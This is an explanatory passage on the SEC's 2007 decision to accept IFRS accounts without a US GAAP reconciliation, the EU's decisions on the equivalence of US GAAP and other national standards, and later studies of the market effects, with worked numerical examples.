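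Suppose a European bank's customers can withdraw their deposits at any time but usually leave them for years. The bank pays a steady, low rate on the deposits and lends the money at rates that move with the market. To protect itself against a fall in rates, it buys a swap, a contract under which it receives a fixed rate and pays a variable one. Market rates then rise, and the swap loses €10 million in value. The deposits become more valuable to the bank, because replacing them with other long-term funding would now cost more.

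The EU's version lets the bank record a gain on the deposits to offset the loss on the swap, so profit hardly changes. The IASB's text doesn't allow this for deposits that customers can withdraw on demand, so the bank's profit is €10 million lower unless it qualifies for another kind of hedge accounting.

If the bank uses the EU's exception, it can't state that it complies with IFRS as issued by the IASB. It must then reconcile its profit and equity to US GAAP, including differences unrelated to hedging. But the exception is optional, and a bank that doesn't use it can comply with both versions. Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Lloyds told the SEC that they were in this position.

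The SEC gave temporary relief to EU companies that had already used the exception in their SEC filings, because they had done so before knowing it would matter. For two financial years, they could reconcile to the IASB's text instead of US GAAP. The imaginary bank, with a December year-end, could do this for 2007 and 2008. For 2009, it had to give up the exception or return to a full US GAAP reconciliation. Accounts for years before 2007 that used the exception still needed the US GAAP reconciliation.

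The SEC refused the EU's version of IFRS over seven paragraphs that few companies used. Its stated reason was that accepting national versions would do less to encourage a single global standard. It had warned in the proposal against "a multiplicity of standards under the same name". If it had accepted national versions, investors who had learned IFRS would have had to check which version a company used and what the difference meant.

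Naming one text also had a practical advantage that the SEC did not emphasize. If the SEC had accepted the EU's version, it would have had to follow each European endorsement decision and judge whether the result was still good enough. Other countries would probably have asked for the same treatment. With only one accepted text, the SEC could leave companies and their auditors to find any departures from it.

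The approach can be hard on companies. If the IASB replaces a standard from January with one that conflicts with it, and the EU takes another year to endorse the new one, European law requires a company to follow the old standard in the meantime. The company must then reconcile to US GAAP for that year because of a delay it can't control. Several issuers raised this problem in 2007, but the SEC offered no standing relief, probably because that would have weakened the pressure on the EU to keep its version identical to the IASB's.

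### The debate over ending the reconciliation

Foreign companies, accounting firms, law firms and some investors supported the change. They argued that the reconciliation was highly technical and few people understood it. Novartis and Nokia said that analysts rarely asked about theirs. Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and a group of professional investors called the Corporate Reporting Users' Forum found the reconciliation of little use in judging IFRS accounts. Conrad Hewitt, who had succeeded Nicolaisen as chief accountant, told the senators that the information in the reconciliation was about seven months old when companies filed it.

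Other investors and analysts said they did use it. The investment firm Maverick Capital and the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's, among others, used the schedules to compare foreign companies with American ones. Ciesielski replied to Hewitt that if the figures were out of date, the SEC should require them more often. Senator Jack Reed, who chaired the hearing, noted that Standard & Poor's planned to keep asking companies for the figures privately. He asked why public investors should not see them if companies were going to prepare them anyway.

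Opponents also pointed to the size of the differences. Teri Yohn, an accounting professor at Indiana University, testified that the reconciling difference averaged about 13% of shareholders' equity in recent data. Research also showed that the gap between IFRS and US GAAP earnings helped explain changes in share prices, which suggested that investors used the information. Yohn recommended keeping the reconciliation until the differences became immaterial. The 13% average may not describe a typical company, since a few very large differences can raise it, but it does show that convergence was far from complete in 2007.

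Ciesielski gave an example of a difference that investors could not work out for themselves. Before the boards changed their rules, IFRS allowed some merging companies to add their existing book values together. US GAAP treated the same merger as a purchase and recorded the acquired assets at their current value. Suppose a company paid 500 for a rival with a book value of 300, and the extra 200 was the value of patents with 20 years left. The patents would reduce profit by 10 a year for 20 years under US GAAP, but not under IFRS. Without the reconciliation, an investor would see the higher IFRS profit each year but would have no reliable way to calculate profit under US GAAP.

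The SEC accepted that such differences existed, and used them to argue that the reconciliation was a poor measure of convergence. It divided them into differences left over from old transactions, those caused by a company choosing different options under each standard, and those that recurred because the standards still conflicted. Only the last group would shrink as the boards aligned their rules. This is a good answer to people who wanted to use the reconciliation to track convergence, but it doesn't answer Ciesielski, because investors comparing profits need to know about an old merger as much as about a current conflict.

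The SEC's broader reply to the loss of information was that, even with a reconciliation, investors still had to work mainly from accounts under a foreign standard, and the reconciliation did not turn these into full US GAAP accounts. The change affected only about 140 companies at first, a small number for the US market, and investors could learn IFRS from free materials. The SEC conceded that investors who had used the reconciliation would lose something, and that some might demand a higher return. It also noted a drawback in how companies might apply IFRS, since some had chosen the option closest to US GAAP to have fewer differences to explain and would lose that reason to do so.

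AIG, BP and the rating agency Fitch suggested a compromise in which companies could stop calculating the differences but would still describe them in words, much as the SEC had allowed in annual reports before 1982. Investors would have learned about the old merger but not its effect on profit. The SEC did not require these descriptions.

The two sides disagreed most about whether convergence would continue without the reconciliation. Opponents thought that foreign companies had supported convergence mainly to get rid of the reconciliation. Robert Herz, the FASB's chairman, supported the SEC's proposal but agreed that some people abroad saw convergence as a condition of access to American markets and would want it to stop. Tweedie promised that it would continue whatever the SEC decided. The SEC expected investors' demand for comparable accounts to keep up the pressure for convergence. Ciesielski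 objected to relying on a process whose outcome nobody knew, and compared this to smoking on the grounds that scientists were looking for a cure for lung cancer.

### What the SEC thought the change would save

The SEC estimated that ending the reconciliation would cut the work on Form 20-F by 5%, or 132 hours for each company. It assumed that the company's own staff did a quarter of this work and that outside professionals did the rest at $400 an hour.

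| | Per company | 140 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | 33 hours | 4,620 hours |
| Outside work saved | 99 hours | 13,860 hours |
| Outside fees saved | $39,600 | $5.5 million |

Including smaller savings on other forms, the total savings came to 4,945 hours of staff time and about $5.9 million in fees each year. A footnote in the same release gives lower totals of 3,943 hours and $4.7 million. These probably come from the proposal, which assumed 110 companies instead of 140.

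At an SEC meeting in March 2007, an executive named Duverne estimated that ending the reconciliation would save his company $25 million, the business publication CFO reported. That is more than 600 times the SEC's estimate of outside fees for one company, and more than four times its total for all companies. The drinks company Diageo and the agricultural company Syngenta told the SEC that its estimate was too low. The SEC replied that the time varied greatly between companies, and kept the 5% figure.

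The estimates may differ partly because they cover different work. A large company might count the cost of running a second set of accounting records all year, while the SEC estimated the time needed to complete a form. Companies that wanted the change also had a reason to give high figures. The SEC's figure depends almost entirely on the 5% assumption, so it offers little help in choosing between the estimates. The SEC ended the IFRS reconciliation without good cost data, which it had also lacked when it extended the Canadian reconciliation fourteen years earlier.

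Some politicians hoped the decision would also lead foreign companies to sell more shares in the United States. Senator Charles Schumer blamed the reconciliation for much of the decline in those sales. But John White, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, told the hearing that he did not expect a significant increase in listings and that he believed nobody at the SEC had analyzed the question. White said the main aim was to move toward one global set of standards. If so, the most important test of the decision was whether American companies would adopt IFRS too.

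### IFRS for American companies

In August 2007, a month after the proposal for foreign issuers, the SEC asked whether it should let domestic companies choose between IFRS and US GAAP. Herz opposed an open choice because investors would have to understand two systems for American companies indefinitely. He preferred to move all public companies to an improved version of IFRS by an agreed date. Universities had barely begun to teach IFRS, and Yohn said even large audit firms were asking them for help.

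The SEC's legal authority to recognize IFRS in this way was also disputed. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant who had helped draft a section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on recognizing accounting standards, thought the SEC needed Congress's approval, while White believed it could act alone.

In November 2008 the SEC proposed a new roadmap, this time for domestic companies. It planned to decide in 2011 whether to require IFRS from 2014, and to let some large companies start earlier. In February 2010 it dropped the early start, moved the earliest date for requiring IFRS to about 2015 and gave its staff a plan for studying the remaining problems.

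The staff published their final report in July 2012 and made no recommendation. They found little support among American companies and investors for simply adopting the IASB's standards as US law. Changing systems would be expensive, and IFRS still lacked full standards for industries such as insurance and mining. The staff also found that countries applied IFRS differently, and they worried about the IASB's reliance on voluntary contributions, some from large audit firms. Investors and companies had raised most of these problems in 2007, but the SEC judged them not serious enough to stop it from accepting IFRS from foreign issuers.

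The two judgments are compatible. A foreign company that already used IFRS saved money when the SEC accepted its accounts, while an American company would have had to replace its accounting system. Acceptance affected about 140 companies at first, and adoption would have affected about 10,000. The SEC could also restore the reconciliation requirement if IFRS got worse, but moving the whole country back to US GAAP would have been much harder.

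The SEC has never made the decision it planned for 2011. Domestic companies must still use US GAAP, so an American drug company cannot file IFRS accounts in the United States, although a Swiss rival can. In 2014 the SEC's chief accountant suggested letting domestic companies publish some IFRS figures as a supplement, but the SEC did not adopt a rule.

Convergence continued after 2007, though some opponents had feared it would stop, but it did not reach its goal. In 2014 the boards issued nearly identical standards on revenue. Tweedie had called both boards' old lease standards "hopeless" because they kept most leases off the balance sheet. The new ones, issued in 2016 after years of work, put most leases on it. But US GAAP still spreads the cost of many leases evenly over their term, while IFRS generally charges more in the early years. An airline that rents its planes can therefore report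 different profits under the two systems, and a foreign airline using IFRS does not have to give American investors the US GAAP figure.

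## Judging equivalence: how the EU accepted US GAAP

While European companies were asking to use IFRS in New York, American companies wanted to keep using US GAAP in Europe. EU laws on prospectuses and regular reports required foreign issuers on EU regulated markets to use the EU's version of IFRS or an equivalent standard. This rule was due to apply from January 2007, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, postponed it to January 2009. The Commission had to decide which countries' standards were equivalent by mid-2008, but it did not adopt its final decision until that December. If US GAAP had not been found equivalent, an American company could have faced more work in Europe than a European company had ever faced in the United States, because the prospectus rules required companies to restate their accounts fully under IFRS, not just reconcile them.

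### The test

Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1569/2007* (European Commission, 2007), a country's accounting standards may count as equivalent to IFRS if they let investors make "a similar assessment" of the issuer's finances and prospects to the one they would make from IFRS accounts. The assessments must be similar enough that investors are "likely to make the same decisions" about buying, keeping or selling the issuer's securities.

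Equivalence depends on what a knowledgeable reader can work out from the whole document, including the notes, so the two sets of figures don't have to match. Suppose a company earns 100 under IFRS and 94 under US GAAP, and an investor is willing to pay 15 times its profit. The investor would pay up to 1,500 based on the IFRS figure and 1,410 based on the US GAAP figure. If the market values the company at 1,450, the investor would buy after reading the IFRS accounts but not after reading the US GAAP accounts. But if the notes to the US GAAP accounts explain the difference of 6, the investor can correct for it and make the same decision either way.

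The test is about investors' behavior, but most of the evidence concerned accounting rules. The Commission took advice from the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), a body of national regulators that the European Securities and Markets Authority replaced in 2011. CESR asked the foreign standard setters how their rules differed from IFRS, consulted experts and academic research, and judged which differences would matter to investors. It did not measure the differences in companies' published figures.

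The Commission can decide on equivalence on its own initiative, or at the request of an EU member state's regulator or of the foreign authority responsible for accounting standards or market supervision. A company cannot apply for a decision. The Commission consults CESR, seeks the opinion of a committee of member states and publishes its decision.

### CESR's first answer

The Commission first asked CESR for advice on American, Canadian and Japanese standards in June 2004. It told CESR to prioritize investor protection and to ignore both the work on convergence and whether the other country accepted IFRS.

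CESR's *Technical Advice on Equivalence of Certain Third Country GAAP* (2005) found all three sets of standards equivalent as a whole, provided that companies dealt with certain differences, for which it proposed three remedies.

| Remedy | What the company would add | Example under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure A | An explanation, or missing facts such as market values, with no recalculation under IFRS | The market value of investment property |
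| Disclosure B | The effect of one difference on profit or equity | Development costs |
| Supplementary statement | A shortened balance sheet and income statement, restated for one difference | Certain entities left out of the group accounts |

A company would have to provide a remedy only if the difference was material to it, and its auditor would have to check the result.

CESR rejected a full reconciliation. It cited research suggesting that markets usually price disclosed information correctly, and thought investors' preference for reconciliations often did not justify the extra cost. But it listed nine US GAAP differences that called for Disclosure B, so a company with many of them would have done much of the work of a reconciliation without calculating the total effect. FEE, a federation of European accountants, suggested considering an interim period without remedies, since convergence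 was likely to remove some of the differences.

### A difference that passed

LIFO ("last in, first out") is a method of valuing inventory that assumes a company sells its most recently bought goods first. US GAAP allows LIFO, but IFRS forbids it. Many IFRS companies instead use FIFO ("first in, first out"), which assumes they sell their oldest goods first.

Imagine an American steel distributor that starts the year with no stock. It buys 100 tonnes at $500 a tonne and later another 100 tonnes at $600. It then sells 100 tonnes at $700. Ignoring tax and other costs, its accounts would look like this:

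| | LIFO | FIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Cost of the steel sold | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of the remaining steel | $50,000 | $60,000 |

Profit under FIFO is twice as high. If investors saw only the LIFO profit, the difference would seem to fail the test, because they might well make a different decision. But CESR noted that the SEC requires companies using LIFO to give the FIFO value of their inventory in the notes. An investor can see that the remaining steel would be worth $10,000 more under FIFO and add this to the year's profit. In later years, the investor would add only the change in this difference since the year before.

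CESR therefore judged the difference insignificant for companies that follow the SEC's disclosure rules. An American company not registered with the SEC might not publish the FIFO value, so it would have to provide Disclosure B.

CESR's reasoning also applies to the three differences between the IFRS and US GAAP accounts of the manufacturer in the first section. CESR considered development costs significant, because American companies disclosed their total research and development spending but not how much of it IFRS would treat as an asset. It considered recoveries in inventory value insignificant, because companies usually sell their stock quickly. It also dismissed the difference over revalued buildings, although this had the largest effect on the manufacturer's equity. IFRS allows historical cost, so an IFRS company could value its buildings the same way as an American company using that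 method.

That last argument is reasonable if the aim is to treat American companies no more strictly than European ones. It is less helpful to an investor comparing two companies that have made different choices, but investors already had that problem under IFRS.

### A difference that did not pass

CESR was stricter about qualifying special-purpose entities, which were separate legal entities often set up to hold loans. US GAAP let a company leave them out of its group accounts in some cases where IFRS would have required it to include them.

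Suppose a bank reports assets of 1,000 and equity of 80 under US GAAP, which lets it leave out an entity holding another 500 in loans, funded entirely by debt. The bank's equity is 8% of its assets. If IFRS requires the bank to include the entity, its assets rise to 1,500 while its equity stays at 80, or 5.3% of assets, which makes the bank look much more exposed to losses.

CESR concluded that a note would not be enough, because leaving out an entity can affect so much of the accounts. It wanted companies with material entities of this kind to publish a supplementary balance sheet and income statement that included them.

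### From remedies to convergence

In December 2007, CESR published new draft advice that favored a broad judgment over its earlier list of differences and remedies (CESR 2007). Differences could remain as long as the standard setters had a sensible long-term program to deal with them and were actively carrying it out.

CESR gave several reasons. Any list would soon be out of date because the FASB and the IASB were writing new standards together. The SEC had just accepted IFRS without requiring a particular degree of convergence. Some market participants argued that once the EU had declared a standard equivalent, it had no legal power to demand extra disclosures from companies using it. Audit firms doubted that they could vouch for disclosures that the company's accounting standards did not require.

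These are good reasons to doubt that the remedies would have worked, but they don't show that investors no longer needed the information. CESR said the two boards were addressing the main differences from its 2005 advice. An appendix to the draft gives a less encouraging picture:

- New standards on mergers were almost finished, and an American rule had largely settled the treatment of share options for staff.
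- Work on development costs was still at the research stage.
- The boards had long-term projects on which entities to include in group accounts, but had published nothing yet.
- Neither board had impairment, the writing down of assets that have lost value, on its agenda.
- The boards had no specific plans on agriculture or on the cost of replacing parts of an asset.

In its final advice in March 2008, CESR (2008) recommended finding US GAAP equivalent. The blog post *CESR finds US GAAP Equivalent to IFRS* (2008) observed that CESR seemed to have dropped its earlier proposals. European Commission staff agreed in April, although the Commission's *Report on convergence between International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) and third country* (2008) acknowledged that work on group accounts, impairment and intangible assets was unfinished.

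The EU thus accepted US GAAP without the supplementary statement on special-purpose entities that CESR had considered necessary in 2005. It did so in December 2008, during a financial crisis that had shown investors how much risk banks could keep off their balance sheets. The FASB abolished the exemption for these entities in 2009, effective 2010. Relying on convergence therefore worked in that case, but only after a delay. US GAAP and IFRS still treat development costs and LIFO differently.

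### The temporary route

Some countries were planning to replace or rewrite their standards but had not finished. The 2007 regulation let the Commission accept their existing standards until the end of 2011 at the latest. A country could qualify in one of three ways:

- It publicly committed by mid-2008 to converge its standards with IFRS by the end of 2011, and had a full program with enough resources to do so.
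- It publicly committed by mid-2008 to adopt IFRS itself by the end of 2011, and was taking effective steps toward this.
- It reached a mutual recognition agreement with the EU before the end of 2008.

The Commission had to check regularly whether countries on the convergence route still met the conditions, and amend its decision if they did not.

China was the hardest case. It had adapted its new standards from IFRS to suit local circumstances, and about 1,400 listed companies started using them in 2007. As written, these standards were closer to IFRS than US GAAP was. But when CESR drafted its advice, no company had yet published a full year of accounts under them, and most of CESR's information came from the Chinese finance ministry and the IASB. CESR recommended waiting for evidence that companies and auditors were applying the standards properly, or using the temporary route in the meantime.

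CESR had been less demanding in 2005, when it assumed that auditing and enforcement in the United States, Canada and Japan were good enough. It described enforcement there from the authorities' own answers, which it did not verify. The difference is defensible, because the older systems had long track records and China's new standards had none. It also shows that a host regulator can't judge equivalence from the text of a standard alone.

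### The decisions, country by country

*Commission Decision of 12 December 2008* (Decision 2008/961/EC) settled the status of all six countries for annual and half-yearly accounts. A separate regulation applied the same results to prospectuses.

| Country | Status from January 2009 | Main reasons | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Equivalent, no expiry date | Progress on convergence, and the end of the SEC's reconciliation | Still equivalent |
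| Japan | Equivalent, no expiry date | Agreement to remove differences, and no reconciliation for EU companies | Still equivalent |
| China | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Standards close to IFRS, but too little evidence of their use | Equivalent from 2012 |
| Canada | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Commitment to adopt IFRS | Equivalent from 2012 |
| South Korea | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Commitment to adopt IFRS | Equivalent from 2012 |
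| India | Accepted for financial years starting before 2012 | Commitment to adopt IFRS | Extended twice, then lapsed for financial years starting from April 2016 |

The EU accepted Japanese standards as equivalent partly on the basis of changes that Japan had promised but not yet completed. In August 2007 Japan's standard setter had agreed with the IASB to remove the differences that CESR had identified in 2005 by the end of 2008, and the rest by mid-2011. This required 11 new standards, five of which were ready by the end of 2007. The decision let Japanese companies listed in the EU continue to file their accounts under Japanese standards (Financial Services Agency, *Japanese GAAPs are found to be equivalent to IFRS*, 2008).

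Canada and South Korea switched their listed companies to IFRS in 2011, so the equivalence of their national standards now makes little difference to most issuers. India did not adopt IFRS by its deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 310/2012* (2012) and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/1605* (2015) amended the 2007 regulation so that the temporary route could continue. Large Indian companies began moving to new standards modeled on IFRS in April 2016. The EU has not declared these standards equivalent, so an Indian company generally needs accounts under IFRS or another accepted standard for an EU listing.

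### How far was it a bargain?

The EU and the SEC never signed an agreement to accept each other's accounting standards. But there is strong evidence that each side's decision depended partly on the other's.

At a summit in April 2007, EU leaders and the US president agreed to promote conditions for both sides to recognize US GAAP and IFRS without reconciliation by 2009 or sooner. The president's promise did not bind the SEC, which is an independent agency. According to the introduction to the EU's 2007 regulation, which was more explicit, the Commission could find a country's standards equivalent only if that country allowed EU companies to use the EU's version of IFRS. This condition is unrelated to whether investors can understand American accounts, and it contradicts the instructions the Commission gave CESR in 2004.

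SEC Commissioner Paul Atkins linked the two decisions in a speech in Dublin, excerpted in IAS Plus' *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation* (2007). He credited the EU's two-year postponement with helping the move toward equivalence. If the EU had made American companies reconcile their accounts to IFRS, it would in effect have declared the two standards not equivalent, and Atkins thought the SEC would have found it hard to "disagree with our friends". The speech shows that at least one voting commissioner saw European restraint as a reason for American acceptance, but he was only one commissioner, speaking months before the SEC's vote, so it doesn't prove that there was a deal.

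The order of events also fits a bargain. The SEC dropped the reconciliation requirement in November 2007, and CESR cited this a month later as a reason for its new approach. In its 2008 decision, the Commission gave two reasons for accepting US GAAP, one of which was that EU companies using the IASB's text no longer had to reconcile their accounts. The decision also requires the Commission to report quickly to the Council and the European Parliament if any country makes EU companies reconcile.

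Other facts suggest that reciprocity was only part of the explanation. CESR had found US GAAP broadly equivalent in 2005, more than two years before the SEC accepted IFRS. The European Commission also wanted to avoid disrupting European markets, and forcing established American issuers to restate their accounts might have done that. And the SEC accepted IFRS from foreign private issuers whether or not their home country accepted US GAAP.

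The EU did not get everything it had asked for either. It wanted the SEC to accept the EU's version of IFRS, but the SEC accepted only the IASB's text. On a strict reading, this did not meet the condition in the 2007 regulation. The Commission's staff believed that only one EU company was affected, and the Commission accepted US GAAP anyway.

The EU's decision therefore depended more on the SEC's than the SEC's did on the EU's. If the SEC had kept the reconciliation requirement, the Commission would have had to ignore its own condition to accept US GAAP. The SEC, by contrast, acted a year before the EU's final decision and attached no condition about American companies. Reciprocity probably had more influence on the timing of the EU's decision, and on its willingness to drop the remedies, than on its view that the standards were similar.

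### Several national standards or one international text

The EU and the SEC both said they wanted a single set of global accounting standards, but they gave foreign companies different choices.

| A foreign issuer's accounts follow | On an EU regulated market | In an SEC filing |
|---|---|---|
| IFRS as issued by the IASB | Accepted | Accepted |
| The EU's version of IFRS, with a departure from the IASB's text | Accepted | Reconciliation to US GAAP |
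| US GAAP | Accepted | Accepted |
| Japanese or Chinese standards | Accepted | Reconciliation to US GAAP |

The EU's approach saves more companies from preparing extra accounts than the US approach does. A Japanese manufacturer can list in Frankfurt with the accounts it already publishes in Tokyo, but in New York it must reconcile them to US GAAP or switch to IFRS or US GAAP. But investors in Frankfurt may have to compare companies that use several sets of accounting rules, without any schedule of the differences.

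The two approaches also put different kinds of pressure on other countries. The SEC's rule discouraged changes to the IASB's text. The EU offered acceptance in advance to countries that promised to move toward IFRS, and set a deadline to keep them moving. Canada and South Korea kept their promises, but both had announced their plans before the EU's 2007 regulation, so the deadline may have made little difference. When India missed its deadline, the EU gave it more time. The EU set no deadline for the United States or Japan, and it still accepts US GAAP even though the SEC never required American companies to adopt IFRS.

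## Measuring the effects of ending the reconciliation

Supporters and opponents of the SEC's 2007 decision made predictions that researchers could test. If investors needed the reconciliation, shares in the companies that stopped publishing it should have become cheaper or harder to trade. Otherwise, little should have changed, except that the companies would save money. The SEC ended the requirement for only some foreign issuers, so researchers could compare them with the rest.

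### Comparing two groups of companies

Most companies using IFRS last had to include a reconciliation in their reports for 2006. The rules stayed the same for foreign companies using national standards or US GAAP, so changes in the trading of their shares give some idea of how trading in IFRS filers' shares would have changed under the old rule.

Several studies measure the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the higher price at which they will sell it. Dealers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and they widen the spread to protect themselves. If the loss of the reconciliation had left some investors much better informed than others, spreads should have widened. In this invented example, the spread is a percentage of the share price:

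| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that stopped reconciling | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Companies whose rules stayed the same | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.05 |

Spreads widened at the companies in the top row after the SEC ended the reconciliation, but they widened by 0.05 more at the other companies. This comparison, which researchers call difference-in-differences, suggests that ending the reconciliation made spreads 0.05 narrower than they would otherwise have been.

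The comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and the financial crisis makes that doubtful. Companies had six months to file their reports for 2007. For a company that filed at the end of June 2008, the next 90 days included the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Suppose the companies in the top row were larger and safer, and the crisis alone would have widened their spreads by only 0.06. Losing the reconciliation would then have widened them by another 0.04, but the comparison would wrongly show a benefit.

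Kim, Li and Li (2012), in *Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation...*, compared 78 IFRS filers with 162 other foreign companies. The IFRS filers were much larger, with median assets of $30.9 billion against $4.1 billion for the others. Finance and real estate companies made up 19% of the IFRS filers and 13% of the other group, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction from the size difference.

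Most of the IFRS filers were also European, and only two EU companies in the sample used national standards. One was Banco Santander, which followed the Bank of Spain's rules and still published a reconciliation for 2007. Researchers therefore had almost no European companies that still published a reconciliation to compare with those that had stopped.

The studies exclude companies that left the American market. *The Interaction of Voluntary and Mandatory Disclosures*, a doctoral dissertation by Yu (2011), identified 117 foreign issuers using IFRS, 19 of which left American exchanges before the new rule took effect. If the companies that cared least about American investors were the most likely to leave, the studies mostly cover companies with good reason to keep those investors informed.

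### Did investors use the reconciliation?

Before the SEC's decision, researchers had looked for signs that the reconciliation affected share prices or trading. Harris and Muller (1999), in *The market valuation of IAS versus US-GAAP accounting measures using Form 20-F reconciliations*, studied data from 1992 to 1996 on 31 companies that used International Accounting Standards (IAS), the forerunner of IFRS. They found that the earnings adjustment in the reconciliation helped explain the companies' market values, even after controlling for the IAS figures.

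But the results depended on the statistical model. US GAAP figures were more closely related to share returns, and IAS figures to share prices. According to Kim, Li and Li, two later teams found similar links between the reconciliation and share values in data from 2004 to 2006, though one team's results also depended on the model.

These links don't show that anyone read the reconciliation. If US GAAP profit is a good measure of a company's performance, it will tend to rise and fall with the share price even when investors learn about that performance from other sources.

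Trading volume is more direct evidence, because investors who disagree about a filing may trade many shares without moving the price. Chen and Sami (2008) therefore measured unusual trading volume around the dates when 48 companies published their reconciliations between 1995 and 2004. Volume rose more when the gap between IFRS and US GAAP earnings was larger.

On this basis, Lucy Huajing Chen warned before the SEC voted that ending the requirement in a hurry might reduce investor protection. In Arizona State University's *ASU research addresses upcoming SEC decision on earnings reconciliation*, Chen advised the SEC to quantify the costs and benefits first.

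Later evidence was weaker. Kim, Li and Li report that Chen and Sami repeated their test for 2005 and 2006 and still found extra trading, but mainly at companies using IFRS for the first time, with no significant effect at companies that had used it for longer. Plumlee and Plumlee (2007) found no unusual trading around Form 20-F filings between 2002 and 2006, and suggested that the forms arrived too late to be useful. Jiang, Petroni and Wang (2010) found that the reconciliations for 2005 and 2006 had no significant link with trading volume, the volatility of returns or changes in the spread.

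*Impact of ADR Forms 20-F reconciliation on trading volume* (Senteney, Gao and Bazaz, 2015) used a much larger sample of 402 companies from 38 countries, covering 2000 to 2009. It found unusual trading and returns in the three days after a company filed Form 20-F if the company had prepared its accounts under both home-country standards and US GAAP, but not if it had used IFRS. It concluded that American investors considered IFRS as good as US GAAP.

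The timing of the filings is another possible explanation. Among the companies that Kim, Li and Li studied, 18 of the 78 IFRS filers had published their reconciliation for 2006 on Form 6-K before filing Form 20-F, compared with five of the 162 others. A study that looks for a reaction when a company files Form 20-F can miss an earlier reaction to the Form 6-K.

Together, these studies suggest that some investors used the reconciliation in the 1990s and early 2000s. By 2006 they probably relied on it mainly for companies that had just switched to IFRS, whose accounts they had not yet learned to read.

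### What happened to prices and trading

If the reconciliation had been an important part of Form 20-F, the market should have reacted less to the form after the reconciliation was removed. Jiang, Petroni and Wang compared share trading in the few days around filings made before and after the change, and found no evidence of a difference. But they studied only IFRS filers, so they could not separate the effect of the change from that of other events in 2008. Kim, Li and Li added a comparison group and followed each company for 90 days.

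They used several measures of how easily investors could trade. Besides the spread, they counted the days on which a share's price didn't move, which often means trading costs more than the latest news is worth. They also estimated the probability of informed trading from the balance of buy and sell orders. Traders with private news tend to all buy or all sell, so days with very lopsided orders suggest that some people know more than others.

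The table below shows their main averages, in percent. The last column is the change for IFRS filers minus the change for the other companies. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Measure | IFRS filers, 2006 | IFRS filers, 2007 | Others, 2006 | Others, 2007 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread (of share price) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | −2.2 |
| Days with no price change | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
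| Probability of informed trading | 11.9 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 14.8 | −0.3 |
| Return that shareholders required | 9.6 | 12.6 | 11.0 | 13.7 | +0.2 |
| Error in analysts' earnings forecasts (of share price) | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 3.8 | +0.2 |
| Shares held by institutions | 5.3 | 5.2 | 17.6 | 17.3 | +0.2 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning each could easily have arisen by chance. The same was true of several other measures, such as how quickly share prices responded to movements in the whole market.

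In the first row, spreads doubled at the other companies, which were mostly smaller, but widened only a little at IFRS filers. If large companies would have fared better in the 2008 crisis under any rule, this comparison could hide some harm from the loss of the reconciliation. Kim, Li and Li adjusted for size, industry and country, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the crisis may have affected large and small companies differently. They addressed it better by comparing the IFRS filers with American companies of similar size in the same industries, which gave similar results.

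Kim, Li and Li also tested whether the companies that had removed the most information suffered more. This was a good test because the reconciliations had contained large adjustments. In 2006, equity under IFRS and under US GAAP differed by an average of 38% of IFRS equity, although a few extreme cases may account for much of this. They split the IFRS filers by the gap between earnings under the two standards, and found no significant difference between companies with large and small gaps. For companies with large gaps, one measure suggested that their shares had become easier to trade.

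Chakrabarty and Shaw (2012), in *Eliminating the 20-F reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP*, reached the opposite conclusion, that investors had lost useful information. They found that effective spreads, which reflect actual trade prices, widened more around Form 20-F filing dates for IFRS filers than for foreign companies using US GAAP. Among IFRS filers, spreads widened most where the two sets of standards gave very different book values.

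The link with book values is good evidence that accounting differences mattered to traders. But a spread can widen around a filing because some people understand its news before others, or because everyone finds the filing hard to interpret, so it is hard to tell from the spread alone how much investors would have gained from a reconciliation.

Using data from 2005 to 2008, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2015) found in *The SEC's elimination of 20-F reconciliation and information asymmetry* that the gap in knowledge between better and worse informed investors shrank after companies dropped the reconciliation. It shrank more at companies that had stronger incentives to disclose before the change, and at those whose audit fees fell further. The link with disclosure incentives suggests that the reconciliation had kept some companies from reporting in the way they thought most informative. The result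 depends on trading in 2008, when many other things were changing.

### The effect on shareholder wealth

Measures of trading leave out the money that companies saved. Chen and Khurana (2015), in *The Impact of Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation on Shareholder Wealth*, looked at share prices, which should reflect both the expected savings and any expected loss of information. They calculated abnormal returns (the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements don't explain) for events connected with the SEC's decision.

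Shares of US-listed companies using IFRS earned positive abnormal returns over these events. Chen and Khurana found no such gain for US-listed foreign companies using other standards, for American companies or for companies in the IFRS filers' home countries. The home-country comparison is especially helpful because a general rise in European shares would have shown up there too.

The gains were larger for companies that stood to save more, and smaller for those with larger reconciling differences. Suppose two companies expect to save the same amount, but US GAAP changes one's profit by 2% and the other's by 40%. On this evidence, shareholders of the second company would gain less, because the reconciliation they lose is more useful. The apparent loss was smaller for companies that had used IFRS for longer, which fits the earlier finding that investors traded on the reconciliation mainly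 when a company was new to IFRS.

The change in share prices in 2007 is the best evidence on whether the savings outweighed the loss, because it measures both in the same unit. But it reflects what investors expected, and they may have been wrong. The gains also went to existing shareholders, many of whom were not the American investors the SEC has a duty to protect. An American choosing between a Swiss drug company and an American one could have found the comparison harder even as the Swiss company's shares rose.

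Chen advised the SEC in 2007 not to act too fast. The two 2015 studies, which Chen co-authored, support the SEC's decision overall. They don't contradict the earlier work, since investors can make some use of a document that costs more than it is worth to them.

### How companies responded

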